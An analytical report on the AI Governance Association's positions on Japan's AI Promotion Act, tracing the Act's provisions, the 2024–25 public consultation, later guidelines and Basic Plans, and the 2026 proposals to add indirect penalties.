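# The AI Governance Association's recommendations on Japan's AI Promotion Act

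## The association and the law

The AI Governance Association (AIGA, AIガバナンス協会) is a Japanese body that promotes the management of AI risks and advises the government on AI policy. Its members are mostly companies, and it represents more than a hundred of them. In 2024 and 2025 it took part in the debate over the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), Japan's first general statute on AI, which is meant to promote the technology's development and use. The Act sets up a system for making AI policy and obliges businesses to cooperate with that policy, but it carries no penalties. Its effect on how companies build and use AI therefore depends heavily on their own choices.

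### Members, leaders and aims

AIGA was founded in 2023 and became a general incorporated association, a common legal form for Japanese non-profit bodies, in October 2024. It was active in policy well before that. The AI Governance Association's slide deck *AIGAのご紹介と「AIガバナンスナビ」から見える企業実務の課題* (November 2024) lists comments on government documents about AI, copyright and personal data, and an appearance in February 2024 before the AI project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party. AIGA prepares such comments by polling its members and submits them as a collective opinion, so its positions mainly summarise what companies told it.

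The association had 67 regular members in October 2024. By November 2025 it had 126, according to *AIガバナンスをめぐる経営・実務の現状と課題* (Sakuma, 2025). Members come from finance, insurance, telecommunications, IT, manufacturing, infrastructure, human resources and health care, and include global technology companies. Three representative directors led the board in December 2025: Kojin Oshiba, co-founder of the AI security company Robust Intelligence and a director of AI engineering at Cisco; Masashi Namatame, a senior executive of the insurer Tokio Marine Holdings; and Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer and professor at Kyoto University who runs the consultancy Smart Governance. The board also included executives of the recruitment group Recruit, the telecoms company KDDI and the bank MUFG, and a partner of the audit firm Deloitte Tohmatsu.

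AIGA calls itself a forum for everyone with a stake in AI, though its regular members are companies. It defines AI governance as getting the most value out of AI through appropriate risk management, and wants this to become routine in Japan. On this definition, risk management is a means to wider use. Sakuma (2025) gave the reasoning in *AIガバナンスの現在地点とプライバシーガバナンスとの関係*: Japanese companies have little appetite for risk, so without a template for governance they either hold back from AI and lose the benefit, or go ahead without controls and lose the public's trust after an accident. Sakuma's December slides cite government figures in which 55.2% of Japanese companies use generative AI in some part of their work, against 90.6% in the United States and 95.8% in China. These figures are at best suggestive evidence that companies hold back for this reason, because they do not show that missing governance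 causes the gap.

The members have a direct interest in the content of any AI rules, since most would address companies that develop, sell or use AI. A light law costs them less than a strict one. The auditors and consultancies among them also have an opposing interest, because they earn fees when other companies decide that they need better controls. These interests make AIGA's support for voluntary governance weaker evidence than the same view from a consumer group would be, but they don't make its arguments wrong.

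The association is also close to the officials it advises. Habuka once worked at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and was a lead author of its white papers on "agile governance", according to CSIS, an American think tank where Habuka is a fellow. Hiroaki Sakuma, AIGA's executive director, wrote both sets of slides, came from the same ministry and also works at Habuka's consultancy. The title page of *データ活用の基盤となるデータ・AIガバナンスについて* (Sakuma, 2025), a presentation to a government panel on data policy, lists Sakuma as both executive director of AIGA and policy adviser to the Cabinet Secretariat office responsible for digital administrative reform. Sakuma advised that office on rules for using data. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026) lists Sakuma, as AIGA's executive director, among the members of the ministry's panel on AI governance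 in August 2026.

Some of AIGA's outside experts have also served on government panels. In late 2024 AIGA had five "expert members", most of them lawyers. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿* lists one of them, Shinnosuke Fukuoka, as a member of the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会), the panel that did the preparatory work for the Act. Fukuoka and another of the five, Jun Okada, also appear in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, the membership list of its expert panel on AI strategy. Both lists identify them by their law firms, not by AIGA, so the overlap is evidence of access but doesn't show whether AIGA changed anything in the Act.

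### Soft law before the Act

Japan governed AI for years through soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that organisations are expected to follow but that carry no legal penalty. In the presentation *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, economy ministry official Iino (飯野, 2024) traces this approach back to guidelines for AI developers that the communications ministry issued in 2017. The government published principles for a "human-centred" AI society in 2019, and guidelines for users of AI followed later that year. In January 2022, the economy ministry issued a guide to putting the principles into practice.

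By 2024, a company that wanted to use AI responsibly had several overlapping documents to read. In April of that year, the two ministries jointly issued the AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン), voluntary guidance for developers, providers and users of AI. Monolith Law Office's *What is AI Governance for Companies* notes that the guidelines also address public bodies, schools and non-profit organisations. AIGA had commented on the draft in February. Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, added material on the risks of AI agents and of AI that acts in the physical world.

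The main argument for soft law is speed. A detailed statute on a technology that changes every few months may be out of date before it takes effect, whereas a ministry can revise a guideline within months. This reasoning underlies "agile governance", which Habuka's white papers set out. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, Ichikawa (2025), another of AIGA's expert members, links Japan's preference for a "soft-law approach" to its culture and society as well as to its wish to promote innovation.

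The weakness of guidelines is that a company can ignore them if it does not want to follow them and does not fear for its reputation or contracts. The study group's interim report of February 2025 proposed keeping the guidelines and supporting them with some legislation. By the end of that month, the government had submitted a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

### What the Act contains

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, the day of promulgation, and the chapters on the national plan and the headquarters followed on 1 September. The Act has 28 articles, and lawyers class it as a "basic law" (基本法), a familiar type of Japanese statute that sets out principles and the policies the government should make. Most of its provisions therefore address the state. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research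 and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), gives its purpose as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy. Article 3(4) recognises that AI used for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods may assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and calls for transparency and other measures in response.

Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters within the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts national policy and coordinates the ministries. It may request documents and explanations from public bodies, and it may ask anyone else, including private companies, to cooperate if it finds this "particularly necessary". Its main product is the AI Basic Plan, the national plan for AI policy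 that Article 18 requires. The Cabinet must approve the plan and the Prime Minister must publish it. The first plan dates from December 2025.

Article 7 is the important provision for companies. It covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone who uses AI in business, so it applies both to the company that trained a chatbot and to a bank whose staff draft letters with it. Businesses are "to endeavor" to make active use of AI. Their second duty is stronger, as they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take.

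The second limb places a legal duty on businesses to cooperate, though one without a sanction. Articles 6 and 8 require research institutes and citizens only to endeavor to cooperate, but Article 7 drops that qualification for businesses. *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, by the American data policy think tank FPF, describes the businesses' duty as a non-binding one to "endeavor to cooperate", which the text does not support. *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, draws the same distinction between the articles from the Japanese wording. It adds that the responsible minister told the Diet that the Act also applies to foreign companies doing business with people in Japan.

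Article 13 of the Act requires the government to issue guidelines for the proper development and use of AI, in keeping with international norms. This gives soft law a statutory basis, although the resulting appropriateness guideline of December 2025 does not bind companies.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. The government is to collect information on AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed citizens' rights, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, it is to give businesses guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Sakuma's July 2025 slides summarise this as a power to investigate risks, which is fair if "investigate" is read in its everyday sense, since the article doesn't let officials enter premises, seize records or compel answers. However, One Asia Lawyers point out that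 the Japanese wording obliges the government to take such measures rather than just allowing it to.

The Act contains no fines or criminal penalties. For comparison, FPF puts the maximum fines under the European Union's AI Act at between €7.5 million and €35 million, or 1% to 7% of worldwide turnover, depending on the breach. Both FPF and One Asia Lawyers cite press reports that Japan's government could instead publicly name companies in serious cases. The Act doesn't mention naming, so the threat depends on how officials interpret "other necessary measures". A public rebuke would harm a bank with millions of retail customers far more than a small developer abroad.

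Both houses attached non-binding resolutions to the bill. In its *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*, the House of Councillors asked the government to weigh the benefits of adopting AI, as well as the reduction of risk, when it writes the plan and the guidelines. According to One Asia Lawyers, the lower house asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy burdens when they investigate. However, it also asked them to consider binding rules, graded by risk, if new dangers appear that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and act on what it finds, but sets no date for this.

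### An example

Suppose a company sells employers an AI service that ranks job applicants. The service marks down people with long gaps in their work history, many of whom had been ill. A fault also causes it to show some applicants' medical details to the wrong employers.

Article 16 allows the government to study the case. Officials can ask the company how the ranking works and what data it uses, and Article 7 obliges the company to cooperate. They can then advise it to change the system, warn the employers, who also count as businesses using AI under Article 7, and share the lessons with other companies. If the case exposes a gap in the guidelines made under Article 13, the government can rewrite them. It might also publish the company's name.

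The government cannot use the Act to order the service off the market, to fine the company for refusing to answer or ignoring the advice, or to award the applicants anything. Nor could it have required the company to test the system or obtain approval before selling it. Those powers would have to come from other laws. The leak falls under Japan's data protection law, which has its own regulator and sanctions. The ranking is harder to address, because an applicant would have to show that it broke an existing rule or gave rise to a claim for damages. The economy ministry published guidance in April 2026 on how current civil liability rules apply to AI. If no existing rule fits, the government has only advice and publicity.

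A dispute at IBM Japan shows how much those other laws can affect a company's use of AI. In 2019 the company announced that it would use AI in personnel evaluation and pay reviews, and a labour union objected that the system threatened privacy, might discriminate and could not be checked. According to Sakuma's July slides, the case went to the Tokyo labour commission and was settled in August 2024, before the AI Promotion Act existed. The company agreed to disclose every item the AI considered and explain how each related to its pay rules. It also agreed to disclose what the AI had proposed where this was needed to explain a decision against an employee, and to consult the union over any later doubts about the use of AI.

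## Comments on the study group's interim report

The Act's light design goes back to the AI Institutional Study Group, which the government set up in July 2024 to consider, among other things, whether Japan needed a law on AI. Its 14 members included academics, lawyers, people from technology companies and an official of the national association of consumer advisers. In August and September it heard 15 witnesses, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, the telecoms company NTT and the city of Kobe. The witnesses did not include AIGA or any creators' organisation. At the end of December the study group published a draft of its interim report, *中間とりまとめ（案）* (2024), and invited public comments.

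### What the draft proposed

The study group wanted a stronger central body to steer AI policy from research to everyday use. This body would write a national strategy and have a legal right to ask ministries for cooperation. The government would also issue a guideline and encourage businesses to follow it voluntarily. The guideline would be consistent with the Hiroshima AI Process, under which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a code of conduct for AI in 2023.

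If AI seriously infringed people's rights, or seemed likely to, officials would look for the cause, advise those involved and tell the public what they had learned. They would need information that companies hold, so the study group recommended a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign businesses to cooperate. Medical devices, self-driving cars and essential infrastructure would stay under the ministries and laws that already covered them.

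The study group proposed binding rules only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. It reasoned that penalties make a rule easier to enforce, but that officials need time to define exactly what the rule forbids, and the result is hard to adapt. It also thought Japanese companies were so careful about compliance that a new rule might make them hold back from research and services more than necessary. As a middle course, it suggested that a statute could set out the duties of businesses without penalties and still influence what they do. Article 7 of the Act later took this form.

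### The consultation

The consultation ran from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and drew 4,557 comments. In *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果*, the study group's secretariat (2025) counted 4,217 comments from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. The 38 included AIGA, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations. Individuals wrote mostly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation, and many of them wanted rules with penalties. The organisations were more concerned with the proposed investigations and certification schemes, which they feared would be burdensome or expose trade secrets.

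People who answer a consultation are not a representative sample of the public, but the draft itself cited a KPMG survey of 17 countries that also found unease in Japan. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, while 77% thought AI needed regulation. The figures don't show what kind of regulation people wanted.

Some industry groups criticized the study group's reasoning. JEITA, the electronics industry association, objected to the premise that Japanese companies are unusually law-abiding, because foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. The draft itself said so in its section on foreign businesses. Japanese companies' behavior is weak evidence of whether foreign developers will follow Japanese guidelines, so the premise supports voluntary rules for only part of the market. JEITA also wanted the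 government to explain, whenever it regulated, why voluntary effort would not be enough. FDUA, an association that promotes the use of data in finance, asked for concrete examples of when it would not be. The final report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), issued on 4 February, repeated the test of whether voluntary effort is enough without saying how to apply it.

### What AIGA asked for

The secretariat listed AIGA as a source of 25 comments. It edited some of the comments it published and did not reproduce AIGA's submission, so these 25 are officials' summaries of the association's positions.

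AIGA supported the draft's main aims of pursuing innovation and risk management together, cooperating internationally, and building a system that other countries could use as a model. It also wanted foreign businesses to face the same rules as Japanese ones, and wanted those rules to be manageable for start-ups. The draft already included all of these points, and the final report kept them.

AIGA's main request, made together with Fujitsu, Salesforce and the Business Software Alliance, was that the planned guideline set only a broad direction consistent with the AI Guidelines for Business. They argued that detailed rules at this stage could hold back innovation. AIGA added that the existing guidelines already covered what the Hiroshima AI Process requires. Officials merely noted the comment. The final report was more specific, listing measures to reduce inappropriate outputs, disclosure of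 a system's risks, and appropriate transparency about training data as subjects for the guideline to consider. The secretariat presented this addition as a response to people who had asked for binding law and penalties.

On transparency, AIGA pointed out that companies along the supply chain know different amounts about an AI system and have to work together to close the gap. It wanted any concrete rules to build on businesses' existing contract practice. NTT Data, a large IT company, thought contracts weren't enough for part of the problem and favoured legally requiring developers to inform the companies that build services on their models. NTT Data's view better suits buyers with little bargaining power. A small Japanese firm that uses a large foreign developer's model will often have to accept standard terms, and if those terms don't entitle it to information about the model's risks, existing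 contract practice doesn't help it. The final report kept the draft's position that companies should share information, but only as far as truly needed.

AIGA also wanted to limit new duties after accidents. It and the security company Palo Alto Networks argued that any reporting of AI incidents should cover clearly defined, serious harm and use the same criteria as existing schemes, such as those for cybersecurity incidents. A bank whose AI system leaks customer data may already have to report the leak under other laws, so a second scheme with different criteria could require it to report the same leak twice. AIGA wanted the government to close gaps by updating the laws that already apply to each use of AI. The final report kept the interim report's preference for existing law but did not define a serious incident.

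The industry disagreed about certification. Bengo4.com, an online legal services company, opposed creating a scheme, and Amazon said the standards and institutions needed for independent audits of AI did not yet exist. AIGA was more open to the idea and asked for schemes designed around particular uses, with different levels of assurance for different purposes. The draft had already suggested such levels. A tiered scheme would create work for the audit firms among AIGA's members, but the design is sensible anyway, because a tool that summarises meetings needs less checking than one that assesses loan applicants.

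The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. AIGA also warned that a threshold based on size could miss dangerous uses of smaller models, and said any regulation should also consider what a system is for and how sensitive its training data is. As in the example of the recruitment service, a small model can treat thousands of applicants unfairly. The draft had already questioned thresholds based on size, and that passage did not change in the final version.

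The remaining suggestions left no visible trace in the final report:

- Companies that operate globally should be able to use the Hiroshima AI Process's reporting framework, which JEITA also proposed.
- The national strategy should discuss AI adoption by private companies and more efficient public services.
- Guidelines for government purchases of AI should settle what government information a system may handle, and for what purposes its developer or provider may use that information.
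- The government should announce meetings in advance and consider admitting observers.

### Changes of wording

Eight of the 25 comments asked for specific changes to the text. Officials promised a revision in four cases.

| AIGA's request | Official reply | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "laws without regulation" with a clearer phrase, such as "laws without sanctions" | Will revise | Changed to "laws without penalties" |
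| Replace an unfamiliar phrase about democratic, accountable administration with "democracy and human rights" | Will revise | Phrase kept, with "fundamental human rights, especially the right to privacy" added |
| Make clear that only the Japanese title of the Council of Europe's AI convention is provisional | Will revise | Footnote added |
| Write "transparency and appropriateness", because the draft treats them as separate aims | Will revise | Changed |
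| Promise businesses as much predictability as possible, because a statute can hardly draw clear lines | Noted, with the explanation that the lines need not be in a statute | Unchanged |
| Describe the risks in the introduction more broadly | Noted | Unchanged |
| Mention ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations | Noted, with the explanation that the introduction covers governments and international talks | Unchanged |
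| Say that ministries will deal separately with security, privacy, intellectual property, competition and the environment | Noted | Sentence on intellectual property added |

The first change is the most useful. It revises the sentence describing the middle course that the Act later took. The original phrase, "laws without regulation", left it unclear whether such a law could impose duties. The new wording makes clear that it can impose duties but carries no penalties, without altering the study group's policy.

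AIGA probably contributed to three of the four promised revisions, since the secretariat named no other commenter in connection with them and responded directly to AIGA's points. An individual had also asked for the fourth, the footnote on the convention. The added sentence on intellectual property is weaker evidence of AIGA's influence because officials had only noted its comment, and many other people had written about copyright.

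### The dispute over penalties

AIGA took no position on penalties in any of its 25 comments. It asked for the phrase "laws without sanctions" to make a sentence clearer, so the request does not show that AIGA opposed penalties.

The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟) is a business lobby led by Hiroshi Mikitani, the founder of the online retailer Rakuten. In *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), it argued that penalties could discourage research and innovation, and that the government should rely on duties without them. It wanted soft law with a minimum of binding law. But it accepted investigations of industry, and the legal arrangements they required, as a way to deal with malicious companies. It said officials should agree on the threshold for an investigation with business and publish a clear policy to prevent excessive inquiries.

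The lobby and AIGA agreed that Japan should treat foreign companies equally and make use of existing laws. The lobby wanted to keep credit scoring out of the new law, for example, because Japan already regulates lending. They emphasised different problems with separating permitted from forbidden conduct. AIGA doubted that legislation could do this precisely, while the lobby complained that companies could not tell which uses of AI were improper, and asked the government to lead the country towards a consensus. Until then, the lobby wanted companies that promote AI boldly to be spared unintended legal liability. That would leave people harmed in the meantime to bear the consequences of the uncertainty, and the lobby proposed nothing for them.

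Creators and publishers made a strong case for binding rules on training data. According to the secretariat's summary, the Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted AI companies to keep records of the works they used for training and give those concerned prompt access to them. The newspaper publishers' association asked for a duty to disclose training data and pointed to the EU, where rights holders can refuse the use of their works under certain conditions. A musician can hardly enforce a right against a developer without knowing whether the developer used the recording, and the developer often has good reason to keep that information private. This is a plausible case for regulation by the study group's own test, because companies are least likely to disclose training data voluntarily when doing so would expose them to claims.

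The main objection, made by the Business Software Alliance, is that disclosure can reveal trade secrets, personal data or security weaknesses. This is a stronger argument for limiting who sees the records, and in how much detail, than for not keeping them or for rejecting the recording industry's proposal for access through a set procedure.

Other supporters of regulation were more concerned with victims of misuse. NAFCA, an association for anime and film culture, wanted mandatory watermarks and protection for people whose voices are used in pornography or to defame them. It noted that publicity rights, which developed to protect celebrities, would not cover ordinary people. The association of consumer advisers asked the government to consider rules for AI that could seriously affect life, health or property, and to judge by the risk whether they were needed. One individual wrote that many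 victims in Japan would put up with an infringement because they could not afford to sue.

In response, the study group added three recent criminal cases to the final report: pornography with celebrities' faces, a computer virus made with generative AI, and a fraud that used an AI-generated female character. These cases show that existing law can apply to people who misuse AI. They don't address the complaint about training data, because none of them gave a rights holder access to a developer's records. On labels for AI-generated content, the study group wrote only that Japan should watch the countries that had begun to require them.

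The comments on penalties may have come too late to matter. On 20 January, three days before the consultation closed, the news agency Jiji reported that the government would leave penalties out of the bill but allow officials to name malicious companies, according to ビジネスと人権リソースセンター's *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針* (2025). On 4 February, the date on the final report, the study group and its parent council took up the revised text at a joint meeting scheduled for half an hour, according to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

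Three weeks later, *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (Habuka, 2025), written for CSIS and not for AIGA, presented the interim report as a sign that Japan favoured a "light touch". Habuka recalled that in early 2024 major new regulation had seemed imminent across the large developed economies. The report was light compared with that expectation, but it still took Japan further into legislation than before, because the study group was now recommending a statute.

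## Recommendations on the Act and how to carry it out

AIGA's views on the Act are harder to establish than its views on the interim report. There is no known formal AIGA opinion on the bill, the enacted law, the appropriateness guideline or either of the two AI Basic Plans. The association may have commented on the guideline, but the Cabinet Office published the comments without naming who wrote them. The available evidence is two talks that Sakuma gave in July and November 2025.

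### The Act as a cycle

On 17 July 2025, seven weeks after the Diet passed the Act, Sakuma spoke at MyData Japan, a conference on personal data. Sakuma said the Act strengthened the government's own organisation and laid down a "PDCA cycle" for dealing with risk. In a PDCA (plan, do, check, act) cycle, a routine from quality management, an organisation plans a measure, tries it, checks the result and corrects the plan.

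The steps on Sakuma's slide are easy to match to articles of the Act, though the slide did not show this. The government plans by writing the Basic Plan and the guideline, ministries and businesses put them into practice, and officials use Article 16 to check the results and correct mistakes.

Sakuma did not ask for any change to the Act in this talk. The Act was one reason for companies to build up their AI governance, alongside investors' growing interest in AI risk. The description is fair, but companies face no penalty for withholding information, and such a cycle corrects mistakes only if the checking works.

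### Four principles for future rules

On 17 November 2025 Sakuma addressed a government panel on rules and systems for using data. Sakuma's slides deal with standards for data and AI together, so they are relevant to how the government might carry out the Act, but they are not a formal comment on it. They don't indicate whether AIGA's members had approved the proposals.

Sakuma argued that organisations have to do two things to control AI. They must find out what society expects of them, through laws, contracts and contact with the people affected, and they must then build those expectations into the technology. There are many ways to combine the two. One company may rely on contracts and human review, another on filters and attacks staged by its own testers. Four recommendations followed:

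- **Rules should depend on risk.** Officials should look at the particular use and the technology behind it, because the interests that need protection differ from case to case.
- **Rules should set goals and be neutral between technologies.** They should ask whether an organisation has achieved the necessary result, and not limit it to one method.
- **All the parties concerned should take part.** Sakuma included both the people affected by the use of data and those whose cooperation the rules need.
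- **Compliance should bring rewards.** Businesses need a reason to follow standards for sharing data, including the governance measures in them.

A Dutch scandal in the same slides illustrates the point about risk. Public authorities used AI to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused more than 20,000 households. The tax authority appears to have treated dual nationality as an important sign of risk in its checks on childcare benefits. A risk-based rule would impose much stricter requirements on such a system than on a program that translates the authority's letters.

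Sakuma suggested three kinds of reward for companies that follow a standard. The government could give them priority in certain public contracts. It could also make standards work together, so that a company that has met one doesn't have to prove the same things again for another. Sakuma's third suggestion was a mechanism for transferring risk. He did not elaborate, but the obvious example is insurance that covers some of a company's losses if it meets the standard. The insurers among AIGA's members could sell such policies.

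Rewards are harder to combine with goal-based rules than the slides suggest. Sakuma wanted them for companies whose governance had reached "a certain level", so somebody has to measure that level. An official awarding a contract can easily check whether a bidder has appointed a person responsible for AI, but not whether it has achieved fairness by a method of its own choice. The government would need auditors, or would have to use lists of prescribed measures, which goal-based rules are supposed to avoid.

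### A goal-based rule in practice

New York City's chatbot for small businesses, another case in Sakuma's slides, shows the difference between the two types of rule. The chatbot told users that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The city had warned users that answers might contain errors and told them to check answers through links, but the chatbot often didn't provide any links.

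Suppose one rule prescribes a method by requiring every public chatbot to display a warning that it can make mistakes. New York would have complied, and an inspector could have confirmed this by looking at the screen, but the restaurant owner would still have received the advice about the cheese.

Now suppose that a goal-based rule requires operators to make sure their chatbots don't advise users to break the law. New York would have violated this rule with or without the warning. To comply, the city could have barred questions about dismissal, had lawyers write the answers to common questions, or tested the chatbot on several hundred typical questions before launch. If a better technique appeared a year later, the city could adopt it without waiting for anyone to amend the rule.

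It is hard to decide when an operator has done enough. No chatbot is right every time, and if three out of a thousand test questions produce illegal advice, the city cannot tell from the rule whether it has complied. A large company can pay lawyers and testers to judge this, but a small one may prefer to be told exactly what to do. The best compromise is probably a binding goal with examples of methods that officials will normally accept.

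### The appropriateness guideline

The government consulted on an outline of the guideline from 21 to 27 November 2025 and on a full draft from 5 to 11 December. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December.

Much of the outline fits what AIGA and Sakuma had asked for. The Cabinet Office's overview lists a risk-based approach, active involvement of stakeholders and an agile response among the outline's basic policies. Sakuma's talk is very unlikely to be the reason, because the consultation on the outline opened only four days later, and officials had probably written most of the outline by then.

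AIGA had asked in January 2025 for a guideline that gave only a broad direction, and the December draft did so. In a passage quoted by the Japan Association of New Economy, officials wrote that they were not setting a single definition or an absolute standard of appropriateness. Each organisation was to decide what to do based on its AI system, the system's purpose and its own role in society.

The draft named values such as fairness, safety and transparency and let organisations judge how much of each was enough. That is looser than a goal-based rule, which leaves the method open but fixes the result. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the December comments, some commenters wanted clearer scope and criteria for transparency and for explaining AI decisions. Companies need those criteria to comply, just as critics need them to show that a company has not complied.

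Disclosure was also disputed. The draft called for information to be disclosed to the extent "technically possible". The newspaper publishers' association wanted officials to replace this condition with a test of whether the information was necessary, because AI developers often cannot explain how their systems reach a result. The objection is a good one, because the condition would require less disclosure from a developer whose system nobody can explain than from one that made its system understandable.

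### The AI Basic Plan

The Cabinet approved the second Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, about seven months after the first. According to One Asia Lawyers, the plan promises an "active and constant review" of the legal framework, including the Act. This is consistent with Sakuma's description of a cycle, although AIGA is not known to have requested it.

The consultations on the plans and the guideline were short. The study group had allowed four weeks for comments on its interim report, but the government allowed a week for each stage of the guideline and five days for the draft of the second plan. The Cabinet Office counted 8,774 comments on that draft, 153 of them from organisations. The Japan Association of New Economy asked for about a month, and said it had made the same complaint about the guideline. During the consultation on the first plan, the newspaper publishers had already questioned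 whether the government meant to respect public opinion at all. The two groups disagree about regulation, which makes their shared complaint more persuasive. A patients' group or a small firm often cannot answer in five days, as a large company with a policy department can, and Sakuma's principle of broad participation requires that they have a real chance to respond.

The table compares the requests with the government's actions up to the second plan. All the requests except the one for a broad guideline come from Sakuma's talk on data and AI.

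| Request | Government action | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline that gives only a broad direction | The draft set no absolute standard | Met |
| Rules that depend on risk | The guideline's outline adopted a risk-based approach | Met in principle |
| Goals instead of prescribed methods | The draft left methods open but also left the required results vague | Partly met |
| Participation by all parties concerned | The outline called for it, but consultations lasted a week or less | Partly met |
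| Priority in procurement | No clear evidence of a scheme | Cannot be judged |
| Recognition across standards | The guideline follows international norms, which is not the same as accepting proof of compliance with another standard | Cannot be judged |
| Risk transfer | No clear evidence of a scheme | Cannot be judged |

### Companies that do not want to comply

Critics of voluntary rules doubt that they reach careless or hostile companies. The objection predates the Act. In 2021, a commenter on the economy ministry's guide to AI governance asked what a company would gain by following a guideline without legal force, or lose by ignoring it, and feared that nobody would consult it. The ministry (経済産業省) replied in *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022) that binding rules across all sectors were not appropriate at that stage, but that governance was still important for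 keeping risks acceptable and getting the most benefit from AI.

People raised the same objection again in November 2025. In some of the 352 comments on the guideline's outline, they called for rules with penalties and for compulsory watermarks or labels that identify AI-generated material at a glance. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the comments, people argued that false information made with AI was already causing harm. In December, others objected that the draft asked businesses to adopt technology for identifying AI output only "as necessary", and wanted a duty instead.

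AIGA is not known to have replied to these calls, but Sakuma's proposed rewards partly address them. A software company that hopes to sell to ministries has a reason to improve its governance if this helps it win contracts. The reward gives no incentive to a person who sells fake celebrity videos, or to a foreign developer with no interest in Japanese public contracts. Careless companies may respond to it, but only if they notice it.

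Investors could put pressure on some companies. Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026), in *透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言*, favour encouraging companies to report voluntarily on their AI. They argue that incentives are more flexible than legal rules while the major countries disagree about regulation, and they point to a rise in shareholder proposals on AI transparency since 2023. This is a reasonable way to influence listed companies, but it doesn't help with private companies whose owners don't mind the risk.

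Penalties have limits too. A duty to label AI-generated images would not stop an anonymous fraudster from removing the label. But it could bind the company that supplies the image generator, which is usually easier to identify and has more to lose. A binding duty is therefore easier to justify for suppliers than for individual users.

Japan has since tried voluntary disclosure on training data. On 26 October 2026 the government began to accept filings under a code that asks generative AI companies to disclose information about their training data and the programs that collect it from the web. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that five companies filed on the first day. Anyone can read the filings, but officials do not examine them. Google and the Japanese company ABEJA said they would not answer rights holders who asked about particular web addresses. One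 day is too short to judge how many companies will take part, but the two refusals are more informative because they concern the kind of information that rights holders had asked for.

The most direct evidence against relying on cooperation comes from a Cabinet Office working group on reform of the legal framework, which reported in November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16 (日本時事新聞, 2026, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*). It did not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so there is no way to tell how serious the refusals were, but they show that the checking step in Sakuma's cycle had failed in some cases.

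### What other business groups asked for

The Japan Association of New Economy supported the guideline's voluntary approach in December 2025, but argued that it required close cooperation with industry. In its comment on the second Basic Plan, the Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA, 2026) called for guidelines and technical measures instead of rigid legislation, and warned that demands for transparency about training data had to be balanced against trade secrets. It also asked the government to inform companies about foreign AI laws and how to comply with them.

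Sakuma's principles allow a wider range of policies than JIPA's position does. A statute with fines can be risk-based, set goals and leave the method open, so the principles neither commit AIGA to opposing penalties nor amount to support for them.

AI developers were divided when the working group heard from six companies on 11 November 2026. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted other countries to accept a single evaluation and report for each model, which resembles Sakuma's request for recognition across standards. Google opposed duties that would apply before a model's release. It wanted any incident reporting to follow existing cybersecurity schemes and cover only cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan, much as AIGA had proposed in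 January 2025. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that did not cover foreign services would put most of the burden on domestic companies.

### The move towards penalties

The working group's proposals would end the Act's complete reliance on voluntary compliance. The group began work on 28 October 2026, and some members said at the first meeting that collecting information voluntarily worked in some areas but not in others. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists the group's seven members: three professors, three people from law and business, and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. One of the lawyers is Jun Okada, an AIGA expert member in 2024. AIGA was not among the companies and organisations heard on 11 November. The group also did not include a consumer or creators' organisation, although the communications ministry's panel on AI governance,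 on which Sakuma sits, has a member from the housewives' federation Shufuren.

Under the outline of 18 November, providers of high-performance AI would have to take measures to keep it safe and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and issue orders. A company could face a penalty for refusing to report or defying the government's instructions, but not simply for neglecting safety. The working group called these "indirect" penalties and did not specify their size. By the end of November the government had settled the main points of an amendment along these lines, according to a Kyodo report carried by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Nippon.com reported the news on 27 November in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

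Several features of the outline match what AIGA wanted. The duty to keep AI safe sets a goal without prescribing a method, and it applies only where the working group sees exceptional risk. The outline also covers foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan, and calls for clear criteria and no duplicate reporting. These overlaps are weak evidence of AIGA's influence, since companies at the hearing asked for much the same things.

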